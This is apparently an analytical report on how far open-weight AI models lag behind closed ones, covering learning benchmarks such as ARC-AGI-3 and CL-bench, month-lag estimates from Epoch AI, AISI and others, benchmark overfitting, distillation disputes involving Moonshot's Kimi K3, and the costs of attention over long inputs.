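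Models often rank differently on level and gain. With a notepad, GPT-5.4 reached a slightly higher level than Sonnet 4.6 but gained less than half as much from experience. General ability doesn't predict gain either. With the full history, Gemini 3 Flash, the smaller and cheaper of the two Gemini models, gained 10 points more than Gemini 3.1 Pro, well beyond the margin of error. It would therefore be unsafe to infer an open-weight model's learning gain from its position on a general index.

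Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. That holds for ACE, and for the notepad with two of the three models, but not for Mem0, which gave GPT-5.4 practically the same gain as the full history. On the leaderboard at Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, where the figures differ somewhat from the paper's, Mem0 is ahead, with a gain of 22.4% to the full history's 18.9%. Still, the full history is at least competitive, which helps users of open-weight models because it needs only a model that can handle a long prompt and no special software from a provider.

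The memory design can matter more than the model. Snorkel AI gives detailed results for one task on which every system scores about 19.8 points with its memory wiped, so a higher score with memory means a larger gain. GPT-5.4 gained 26.4 points with the full history, 14.0 with Mem0, 12.2 with a notepad and almost nothing with ACE. The other four models gained between 13.3 and 16.8 points with the full history. If GPT-5.4 had been tested only with ACE, it would have seemed unable to learn the task.

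Even the best system, Sonnet 4.6 with its full history, improved clearly at forecasting sales and monitoring radio signals but hardly at all on the poker, software and disease tasks. Its gain on the database task arose largely because the memoryless version it was compared with often scored zero. The average of 25.4% is therefore not a reliable guide to how much the system would improve in a seventh domain.

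Adding open-weight models to this benchmark would be easy, but small ones might be uninformative. Asawa and colleagues note that only a very capable model can make progress on the tasks. A model that fails nearly every problem both with and without memory has a gain of zero, whether or not it learned the hidden structure.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests how quickly a model can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game. Unlike ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which come with worked examples, the games have no instructions or stated goal. The player has to infer how the game works and what counts as winning by acting and seeing what changes on the screen. A new player knows almost nothing about the game, so the score mostly reflects what the player learns during play, though practice on similar games may help.

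The score depends on how many actions a model takes as well as on whether it finishes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the organisation set a human baseline with about 500 members of the public. The baseline for each level of a game is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If that number is 40, a model that finishes in 30 actions has learned more efficiently than a typical person, while one that needs 200 probably relied on trial and error. Counting actions measures how much experience a model needs, which most benchmarks don't do.

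R&D World reports that when ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, with Claude Opus 4.6 first at 0.50%. The next generation did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Scores then rose quickly. OpenAI's figures, reproduced by Vellum, put GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% in a different harness.

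In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. Astra's notes were very compact. In a game with extending arms, it numbered the arms and wrote plans such as "retract10 to2", meaning to shorten arm 10 to length 2. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's system for managing long conversations. It preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts the conversation when it gets long, so the model doesn't have to work everything out again from its notes.

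ARC Prize tested Astra at six effort settings in both harnesses:

| Effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scores higher at the lowest effort setting with its reasoning preserved than at the highest setting without it. Much of its shortfall from a perfect score in the Standard harness therefore came from losing its earlier work, rather than from failing to understand the games. At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter harness, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The Provider Adapter runs cost $17,000 to $23,000, compared with $26,000 to $50,000 for the Standard runs.

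OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the higher figure. A footnote there explains that each score is the maximum across effort levels, as Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) points out. This makes little difference here, because all six Provider Adapter scores are close together. The choice of harness matters much more. OpenAI's table compares Astra's 99.9% with 30.2% for Opus 5, but the Opus 5 score probably comes from the Standard harness. If so, Astra's lead would be about 33 points with both models on that harness, instead of 70.

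### Comparing weights and comparing products

The same choice affects any comparison with open-weight models. Suppose an open-weight model scored 40% in the Standard harness. It would trail Astra by 23 points if Astra used the same harness, but by 60 points if Astra used OpenAI's context management. The extra 37 points come from the software around Astra, since its weights are the same in both tests.

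The Standard harness is the better basis for comparing the models' own abilities, because every model plays under the same conditions. It isn't completely neutral, though, because a model trained to rely on preserved reasoning loses more than one used to working from notes.

Someone choosing a model to use cares about the whole product, so the relevant score for Astra is 99.9%. A fair competitor would then be an open-weight model in the best harness its users can build. People who run a model on their own machines have one advantage, because they can save all of its reasoning and put it back into the next prompt, whereas a closed provider hides its model's reasoning and controls what happens to it. It is unclear whether this would help an open-weight model as much as it helps Astra.

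Custom harnesses can raise scores on these games. Developers reported scores of 63.1% in May 2026 and 78.4% in July on the public demonstration games, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. At the time of the May report, the leading models scored below 1% or slightly above it on the semi-private games in ARC Prize's own tests. The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, because developers can adjust a harness to public games until it works.

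The clearest example of an open-weight model playing ARC-AGI-3 is The Duck, a system that won a milestone prize in ARC Prize's annual competition. Its developer, Tufa Labs, runs Qwen 3.6 27B on its own hardware. The model writes code to examine the game, and the harness deletes the oldest messages so that the model can keep playing indefinitely. Tufa Labs found that adding hand-made tools lowered performance and that better base models raised it. This suggests that open-weight models can benefit from a simple harness, but a competition entry doesn't show how an open-weight model would score in the Standard harness, where it could be compared with Astra.

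### Slopes for two open-weight models

ByteDance's benchmark, which supplied the restart experiment with Opus 4.8, also has the best data on how open-weight models improve. It consists of 134 tasks in science, software, optimisation, office work, formal mathematics and games. The model can test its work locally and submit it as often as it likes to a separate judge, which grades it against hidden criteria and sends back a score or comments. Each model made three twelve-hour attempts at every task. These are the average best scores so far, out of 100:

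| Model | Weights | 2 hours | 6 hours | 12 hours | Rise from 2 to 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 39.0 | 48.1 | 51.3 | 12.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 36.8 | 44.5 | 48.4 | 11.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 29.7 | 36.5 | 39.3 | 9.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | Open | 26.0 | 32.9 | 37.4 | 11.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 23.3 | 29.0 | 31.0 | 7.7 |

GLM-5.1 trails Opus 4.8 by 13.0 points after two hours and by 13.9 after twelve, so nearly all of the gap is present by the two-hour mark. Over the next ten hours, GLM-5.1 improves about as much as GPT-5.5 and more than GPT-5.4, although interruptions to OpenAI's service may have hurt GPT-5.4's results. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the other open-weight model, starts lower and improves by 3.7 points less than GLM-5.1. That difference in improvement is larger than the difference between GLM-5.1 and any of the closed models.

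It would be tempting to conclude that GLM-5.1 learns as fast as the best closed models and merely starts lower. But the first two hours also include learning, and a fast learner may have finished most of it by then. *EdgeBench* finds that the average scores closely follow the curve

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

where t is the time in hours, S_max is the score at which the curve levels off, t_mid is the time at which the model reaches half of that score, and β sets how abruptly it improves. Take two learners with S_max = 60 and β = 1, one of which gets halfway in one hour and the other in four. The fast learner scores 40 after two hours and 55 after twelve, while the slow one goes from 20 to 45. The slow learner improves by 25 points in this period and the fast one by only 15.

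The table shows a little of this effect. Opus 4.8 improves more than GLM-5.1 between the second and sixth hours (9.1 points versus 6.9), but GLM-5.1 improves more between the sixth and twelfth (4.5 points versus 3.2). Which model appears to learn faster therefore depends on the period chosen.

To get around this, the researchers picked 18 tasks on which all models do about equally badly at the first attempt, with an average score of 6.9, and measured how much the models improved over the next two hours. By this measure, the speed of learning rose about eightfold between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. A larger share of the newer models' submissions were improvements, so they weren't just submitting more often. Both GPT models are closed, but the equal start makes this measure suitable for comparing them with open-weight ones.

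The gap also varies widely by subject. After twelve hours, GLM-5.1 is only 3.5 points behind Opus 4.8 in professional office work, and ahead of GPT-5.4. In formal mathematics, where the model has to write proofs that a computer can check, it is 30 points behind Opus 4.8. Formal proofs require specialised knowledge as well as the ability to use feedback, so the gap in mathematics may again come mostly from differences in what the models knew at the start.

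Some of the overall gap comes from the setup, which let Opus 4.8 keep up to a million tokens of its work in the prompt before compaction but the open-weight models only 200,000. When the researchers gave Opus 4.8 the smaller limit on 42 of the 134 tasks, its score fell by 5.8 points at two hours and by 4.4 at twelve. If its score fell by the same amounts across all 134, its lead over GLM-5.1 would shrink to about 7 points at two hours and 9.5 at twelve. That lead would grow more over the run than it does in the published scores.

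The larger problem is that the table shows best scores so far, which rise with repeated tries even if the model learns nothing. ByteDance ran its restart experiment only on Opus 4.8, so nobody knows how much of GLM-5.1's 11.4-point rise would also have come from fresh starts. Comparing learning gains would require running the same experiment on an open-weight model, which other researchers could now do because ByteDance has published 51 of the tasks and its testing software.

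## How long the lag is and whether it is shrinking

ByteDance's results don't show how many months open models lag behind, because even the weakest closed model in its table, GPT-5.4, scored higher than GLM-5.1. Most estimates in months come from tests of general ability or hacking, and they range from about two to ten.

Epoch AI has published two estimates using its general index. A study of 17 benchmarks collected about 110 lags using the threshold method, and separated private tests, whose questions are secret, from public ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the hacking performance of leading open-weight models with that of the most similarly performing closed models. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate that Mozilla made by fitting curves to METR's task horizons.

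| Source | Date | Measurement | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General index, average since January 2023 | 3.5 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General index, average since January 2026 | 4 |
| 17-benchmark study | Mid-2026 | Thresholds on nine public tests | 4–6 |
| 17-benchmark study | Mid-2026 | Thresholds on eight private tests | 8–10 |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking, open-weight models of January to September 2025 | 6–10 |
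| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 | 4–7 |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Curves fitted to task horizons | 4.4 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General index, major releases since 2024 | About 2–6 |

Raschka's figures are low partly because he measures the lag on release days, when it is at its lowest. On those days, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95. Kimi K3.1 Pro followed Kimi K3 after about 100 days. If no better open-weight model had come out in between, the lag would have risen from 95 days to 195 and averaged 145, or nearly five months.

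The lag is also longer for anyone who can't use the strongest open-weight model. On 3 December, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 84 days further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Kimi K3 is hard to run because it takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla suggests using at least 64 specialised chips. According to Tom's Hardware, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top model on Artificial Analysis's index in September, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor scored 23 below. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for consumer hardware match the best closed models within a year.

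### Epoch's four months and 8 points

Epoch's two figures for early 2026, four months and 8 index points, don't seem to fit together. The best score on the index has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since growth sped up by 90% in April 2024, a change that Epoch AI links to the rise of reasoning models. At that pace, 8 points take between

8 / 15 × 12 = 6.4 months and 8 / 14 × 12 = 6.9 months

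Epoch says 8 points is similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

The figure in points looks right. On 28 May, the last day of the study, GPT-5.5 Pro led Epoch AI's table with 159.4 points, 7.8 points ahead of the best open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, at 151.6. The mismatch between the gap in points and the lag in months comes mostly from Epoch's lenient 5% rule for catching up. Four months of progress is worth about 5 points, so the rule in effect removes about 3 points from the 8-point gap. When Epoch requires a strictly higher score, the lag is six months, which nearly matches the gap in points.

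Epoch also starts the count later than Raschka does. Suppose the best closed model scores 150 in August, nobody beats it until November, and an open-weight model scores 150 the following March. Raschka would count from August, when a closed model first reached 150, and get a lag of seven months. Epoch would count from November, when 150 stopped being the best score, and get four.

Six months is the better estimate of how long open-weight models took to match a closed model's score in early 2026, since at four months they had only stopped being clearly worse.

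The increase from Epoch's first estimate to its second does not show that the gap grew. The first estimate's 90% confidence intervals, 1.1 to 5.3 months and 0 to 14 points, easily include the second estimate of four months and also include its 8 points. The first study also averaged over almost three years, during which the gap varied a great deal, while the second covers only five months. Open models took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, which they did with DeepSeek-V2, but Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

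### One model, two to eight months behind

Much of the disagreement between estimates comes from the tests. DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 24 April 2026, and several groups have since worked out how far behind it was. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a web page that tracks Artificial Analysis's main index, matches it with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was about two months old. Other tests match it with older models:

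| Test | Closed model at a similar level | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own results | Not specified | 2 |
| Artificial Analysis's main index | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 |
| AISI's narrow hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| AISI's simulated network attacks | Weaker than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 |
| CAISI's tests, some of them secret | GPT-5 | 8 |

Release dates can't explain this spread, because the open-weight model is the same in every row. The lag is short on well-known tests and longer on secret tests and long tasks.

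Task length matters even when the tester stays the same. AISI's 70 narrow tasks each test a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a website. Its best-known simulated attack, The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 computers, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. AISI treats its simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them.

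The broadest evidence on how keeping tests private affects the lag comes from the study of 17 benchmarks, in which open-weight models trail by 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones. The obvious explanation is that open-weight developers train their models towards the public tests, or fail to remove all the test questions from their training data. Epoch AI acknowledges that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and says its own estimates of the lag may therefore be too low.

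But other differences between the two sets of tests could also lengthen the lag on the private ones. Faulty hosting probably affects private tests more. Some of the "private" tests have also been partly exposed to closed developers. OpenAI had access to problems from FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and closed developers' services have received ARC Prize's puzzles. If this exposure helped closed models reach a score sooner, it made the lag look longer. All three of the study's reasoning tests were private, so a real weakness in reasoning would be hard to distinguish from an effect of secrecy.

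The data also vary in quality. Only six of the 17 benchmarks had one independent tester who ran every model under comparable conditions, and many of the scores from 2023 and 2024 are the developers' own. Keeping tests secret probably does have some effect, though its size is much less certain. V4 Pro also trailed by much more on CAISI's held-out tests than on the public ones.

### Points and months since 2024

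Measured in index points, the gap shrank and then grew during 2026. At the end of April, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put GPT-5.5 at 60 on its main index and the best open-weight models at 54. In mid-July, Kimi K3 was 3 points behind Claude Fable 5. Artificial Analysis changed its set of tests in September, after which Kimi K3 trailed Claude Fable 5.1 by 9 points. By November, Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed Fable 5.2 by 18 points.

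The 18-point gap equals about three and a half months of recent progress by closed models, if Artificial Analysis kept the same tests from September to November. That is close to the 93 days that Raschka measured on 3 December, so the gap doesn't mean that open-weight models had fallen much further behind in time. The estimate uses the rise in the best closed score from 53 to 65 in the ten weeks between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2.

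A gap in points also depends heavily on the test. In July, Mozilla announced that the performance gap had narrowed to 3%. But the trade publication UC Today noted that in Mozilla's report, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and the best open-weight model scored 67.9%. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy.

Doubleword calculated the lag separately for each dataset on Artificial Analysis's site and found that the average stayed almost flat at just under five months. The lag in coding fell from 15 months to one or two, while most of the others grew moderately.

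The choice of starting date can reverse the apparent trend in the lag. On *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the lag peaks at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, then falls to between 2 and 3.5 months. In the study of 17 benchmarks, the lag was smallest around DeepSeek R1, in January 2025, and has grown since. A chart is likely to show open-weight models catching up if it starts with V3 and falling behind if it starts with R1, which DeepSeek released less than four weeks later.

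Cloutier and colleagues divide the history into eras, each with its own tests, rather than drawing a single trend line. In the reasoning era, open-weight models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview. In the current agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after 6 months. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era.

Three eras are little evidence for that conclusion, and 6 months is well over half of 8.5. Closed developers have also sped up. On average, they released a new leading model every 120 days in the reasoning era and every 51 days in the agent era. At those rates, they could release about two newer models during the reasoning era's 8.5-month lag and about three during the agent era's lag of 4.8 to 6 months. Open-weight models caught up with the first model of the agent era sooner, but the leaders were probably at least as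 many releases ahead by then.

AISI's figures show the lag shrinking more clearly for hacking, from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. The older range comes from internal tests that AISI has not published in detail. In October, Epoch AI estimated from its own hacking index that the stronger GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind, so the improvement may have been temporary, or Epoch's tests may be harder for open-weight models.

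Many of these estimates use the same data, so they provide less independent evidence than their number implies. The study of 17 benchmarks took almost all its data from Epoch's collection, which also feeds Epoch's index. Raschka, Doubleword and *How far behind is open-source AI?* all use Artificial Analysis. With AISI, CAISI and the tests that Cloutier and colleagues ran themselves, there are roughly five separate sets of results, and these cover some of the same models. Only 23 of the 324 open-weight models in *How far behind is open-source AI?* set a new open-weight record when they came out. The 110 lags in the 17-benchmark study also come from a small number of leading models, many of which are counted on several tests. A few unusually good or bad releases could therefore create a trend.

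### When Mozilla's curves would meet

Mozilla's fit implies the most optimistic outlook for open-weight models. It estimates that they trail closed models by 4.4 months in task horizon, but that their horizon doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open-weight models would eventually catch up.

If open-weight models are now where closed models were 4.4 months ago, they trail by 4.4 / 5.5 = 0.8 doublings. Each month they make up

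1/3.9 − 1/5.5 = 0.075 doublings

so they would draw level after 0.8 / 0.075, or about 11 months. Counting from 1 September 2026, when Mozilla's data ends, that is the summer of 2027. The 4.4 months could instead mean the time that open-weight models need to reach the closed models' present horizon. They would then trail by 4.4 / 3.9 = 1.13 doublings and draw level after about 15 months, in December 2027.

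The same fit implies that the lag was longer in the past, at about eight and a half months in November 2025. This agrees with METR's result for Kimi K2 that month, a horizon of about an hour, roughly level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet from the previous February. So the lag may really have shrunk over that year.

This is a weak forecast because a small change in either doubling time greatly changes when open-weight models would catch up. With doubling times of 4.3 months for open-weight models and 5.0 for closed ones, the wait grows from 11 months to 27. With 3.9 months for open-weight models and 4.0 for closed ones, it would be more than 14 years. METR has tested few open-weight models, so their doubling time is particularly uncertain.

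The forecast also extends far beyond the data. Mozilla estimates that closed models currently handle tasks of 8 to 12 hours. At the earlier meeting point, they would handle tasks of roughly 31 to 46 hours. The curves would then cross, and a year later open-weight models would handle tasks nearly twice as long as closed ones. Closed developers could prevent this by downloading the open-weight models and adopting whatever had made them better.

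### Lags in learning

Of the learning tests covered so far, only CL-bench and ARC-AGI-2 give usable lags. ARC Prize scored Claude Opus 4.6 at about 69% and GPT-5.5 at 85% on ARC-AGI-2. The ARC-AGI-2 lags in the table are minimums, because an earlier closed model may already have reached the lower scores listed there.

| Test and score | Open-weight model | Earlier closed model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
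| CL-bench, 15% | Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | o3, April 2025 | 6.7 |
| CL-bench, 20% | MiniMax M3, June 2026, unverified | GPT-5.1, November 2025 | Up to 7.5 |
| ARC-AGI-2, 60% | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | At least 5.3 |
| ARC-AGI-2, 73% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, September 2026 | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | At least 4.6 |

These lags are longer than most of the figures from general indexes and shorter than the 8 to 10 months on private tests. A fairer comparison uses the same models on both kinds of test. On Epoch's general index, o3 scores 147.3 and Kimi K2 Thinking, released 204 days later, scores 145.6. Kimi's lag in general ability is therefore at least 204 days, and its lag on CL-bench is 204 days. For this pair, there is no sign that learning from a text lags more than general ability.

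Kimi K3, by contrast, was 95 days behind on Raschka's index but more than 160 days behind on ARC-AGI-2. The longer lag on ARC-AGI-2 could mean that it was worse at inferring rules from examples than at other things. It could also be the usual difference between public and private tests, because ARC Prize keeps the puzzles used for these scores secret.

Four lags are too few to show whether the lag in learning differs from the overall lag. Raschka's five lags at release range from 64 to 175 days, with a standard deviation of about 46 days. If learning lags vary as much, an average of four has a standard error of about 23 days, so a difference of less than a month and a half could easily be due to chance. The real uncertainty is larger, since two of the four lags are minimums and one relies on an unverified score.

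It is even harder to tell whether the lag in learning is shrinking. On ARC-AGI-2, the smaller difference in points is weak evidence that it is, because closed models were already close to the maximum. On CL-bench, the lag at 20% may be slightly longer or shorter than at 15%. For learning over repeated attempts, no test has compared the learning gains of open-weight and closed models at two different dates, so the closed models' recent progress at Epoch's board game could have opened an unmeasured gap.

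### Steady catch-up or a hidden gap

One reading of the evidence is that open-weight models trail closed ones by a short and fairly steady lag. A closed developer finds a new method and jumps ahead, others copy it, and the gap closes until the next jump. This would explain why the difference in points swings so much while most estimates of the lag stay between three and seven months. AISI's results support this reading more than the public indexes do, because AISI runs its own hacking tests and still found a shorter lag than in 2025.

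The other reading is that the true lag is longer and growing, but public tests don't show it. Cloutier and colleagues warn that developers can easily raise a public score by training on tasks that closely resemble the test. They still prefer Claude Fable 5 for daily work, partly because of the software around it, even though Kimi K3 beat it on their own combined score. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 significantly weaker at hacking than the latest closed models.

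There is fairly good evidence that public tests understate the lag, but weaker evidence that they hide its growth. In the 17-benchmark study, the lag started smaller on public tests than on private ones, but it grew on both after R1.

Hacking may soon provide a better test of how long the lag is. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in ability in April 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and cautions that its estimate of 4 to 7 months doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat them. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. If an open-weight model matches it on AISI's tests by 23 November, the lag will still be seven months or less. If none does so before 2027, the lag at that level will be more than eight months, longer than any AISI measured for the open-weight models of 2026.

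## What could make open-weight models lag on learning

Different causes should make the lag appear on different tasks. If open-weight developers train their models to do well on known tests, the models should do worse on invented material than on familiar material. If long inputs are too expensive for the developers, the models should do worse on long texts, whether invented or familiar. Less computing power and less data from real use could also hold the models back, while copying from closed models could help them more in some areas than in others.

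### Training toward known tests

A developer can train a model on thousands of problems that resemble those in a public benchmark. Suppose two models each answer 40% of questions correctly on a test of card games, and then one developer trains its model on hundreds of published games, raising its score to 70%. If that practice taught the model nothing general, its 30-point lead will disappear when both models are tested on a newly invented game.

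In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, suspects that Chinese open-weight developers focus slightly more on benchmark scores than American developers of closed models do, because they need to look close to the leaders to raise money and win users. He also finds closed models more robust than open-weight models with similar scores, though he admits that the difference is hard to measure.

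The longer lag on private tests fits this explanation, but other evidence is mixed. According to @IT, Kimi K3 came third on SWE-bench Verified, a public test of fixing software, but only tenth on the Vals Index, which is closer to practical work. Yet it often came first on tests of long-running agents. Training towards tests should also have made Kimi K2 Thinking's lag behind o3 longer on CL-bench, which uses new material, than on Epoch AI's general index, but it was no longer.

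Comparing a model before and after post-training gives more direct evidence. In post-training, developers take a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and train it further to follow instructions and reason. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on 12 kinds of task that require more than finding a fact in a long text. In one task, the model reads a history of rock-paper-scissors games between two artificial players and estimates the probability of each player's next move. A program generates the players' strategies at random, so a model can't know them from training.

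The reasoning versions of Qwen3.5-35B and Nemotron-3-30B did worse than their base versions, by up to one standard deviation of the models' scores. Post-training that raises scores on reasoning tests may therefore weaken other ways of using a prompt. Part of the loss came from the test's limit of about 16,000 extra tokens, which the reasoning versions often used up before they answered, but doubling the limit generally didn't help. Developers of proprietary models rarely release base versions, so outsiders can't check whether those models lose as much.

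### What distillation passes on

In distillation, a developer trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. A developer that has the teacher's weights can make the student imitate the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token w. At each position in a text, training reduces the quantity

Σ P_teacher(w) × log(P_teacher(w) / P_student(w))

which is zero when both models give the same probabilities. A competitor that buys answers from a closed model usually sees only the tokens the teacher chose. It trains the student to make those tokens more likely, without knowing how close the alternatives were.

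What the student can learn depends on what the text contains. In the invented card game, the answer "the six" doesn't help the student play the next hand. The explanation "both cards are hearts, so the lower one wins" shows how to apply a rule from the prompt, and a student that sees many such explanations might learn to apply other rules too.

In an early study, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters liked the models' answers, but the models had mostly picked up ChatGPT's style and improved little on tasks that the training data didn't cover well.

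Newer experiments suggest that students can acquire more than answers. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) finds that students generalise better and memorise less than models trained directly on the same data. The teacher had memorised 1,955 examples that the directly trained model had not, and the student inherited only 18 of them (0.9%). But these students probably learned from the teacher's probabilities, which contain more information than purchased text. In a 2025 machine translation study that the paper cites, students trained on the teacher's finished sentences typically did inherit what it had memorised.

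Student models can also apply a teacher's reasoning to new questions. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) traces the steps in distilled models' answers to science and competition mathematics questions. Steps typical of the teacher were associated with correct answers, which helps explain why distillation improved the students. However, a stronger teacher isn't always better, because small models can struggle with a much stronger model's reasoning. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) measures this mismatch by giving the student part of a correct solution and counting how often the student can finish it.

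These experiments don't measure learning gain, so it is unclear whether distillation passes on the ability to learn in context. If it passes on mostly answers and style, open-weight models should come close to their teachers on the tasks they copied but trail much further on invented material. The lag should shrink on both if distillation passes on ways of working with a prompt.

### The accusations against Moonshot

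In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The exchanges mainly targeted reasoning, coding and tool use.

Anthropic says that in some of these exchanges DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against written requirements instead of writing answers to copy. It says developers also use such exchanges to generate tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes its successful behaviour more likely. A student trained this way has to find solutions itself, so it could learn more than its teacher's answers. Anthropic is a competitor, though, and has not published the records behind these claims.

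The dispute escalated after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in mid-July. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions on 21 July. The next day, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. He also said that Moonshot had built a platform that switched between methods of access to avoid detection, according to The Straits Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*.

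Moonshot's head of enterprise business, Huang Zhenxin, had already denied on 21 July that K3 was a distilled copy and credited its new architecture instead, according to *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026). Hamit (2026) found no public response from the company to Kratsios's accusation by 23 July, but noted that China's government had rejected similar accusations before (*White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*).

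Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied with a joke that the company must have trained K3 in 15 days, since Fable went public on 1 July (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). But Anthropic had first released Fable 5 on 9 June. A US export-control order then made it unavailable for about 20 days, Business Standard reports. The public therefore had access to it for about 17 days before K3 appeared on 16 July. That is probably too short to train a model of K3's size from scratch, but it could be long enough to use Fable's answers in a late stage of training.

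Other researchers objected that the officials had given no evidence. The best public evidence comes from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that he found K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. This suggests that K3's training data included text from Claude, but it doesn't show which version wrote the text, whether Moonshot collected it deliberately or how much it helped. Even Dean Ball of OpenAI, who attacked K3's release, conceded that distillation could not explain its performance.

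### Why long inputs are expensive

A language model uses attention to relate each token to the ones before it. For token i, it computes a list of numbers called a query, q_i, and compares it with a similar list, the key k_j, for every token j up to that point. The weight that token j receives is

a_ij = e^(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m e^(q_i · k_m / √d)

where d is the length of the lists and the sum covers all the tokens up to i. A text of n tokens needs about n²/2 comparisons in each layer of the model. That is 50 million for 10,000 tokens and 500 billion for a million, so a text 100 times as long needs 10,000 times as many comparisons.

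Several open-weight models avoid most of this work. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a mixture of sparse attention, which reads only selected parts of the text, and heavily compressed attention. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) reports that in 21 of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 41 global attention layers, an index scans the text and picks out the 512 most relevant entries, while the other 20 layers read a compressed version with one entry for every 128 tokens.

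However, the index can miss a relevant passage, and compression can blur exact details. Looking up a single rule probably needs only a few entries, but estimating a player's habits from thousands of rounds of rock-paper-scissors needs information from nearly all of those rounds. These schemes might therefore harm learning from many observations more than learning from a rulebook.

Kimi K3 uses a form of linear attention, which replaces most of the comparisons with a running summary of fixed size. In the simplest version, the summary is a table of numbers S, and each token adds the product of its key k and another list, its value v:

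S_new = S_old + v kᵀ

The computation then grows only in proportion to the length of the text. Huang says that ten times the context costs Moonshot ten times as much in training, whereas full attention would require a hundred times as many comparisons. But a summary of fixed size can't preserve every detail as the text gets longer, so developers usually combine linear attention with some layers of full attention. Closed models may make similar compromises, but their developers rarely publish the designs.

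### How the two groups handle long inputs

*CorpusQA*, published in early 2026, tests models on questions about large collections of documents. Open-weight models came close to closed ones at 128,000 tokens but did much worse at a million. At 128,000 tokens, the open-weight Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 78.1 and GPT-5 scored 82.0. At a million, the open-weight MiniMax-M1 scored 11.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 50.7, though the test covered only three models at that length.

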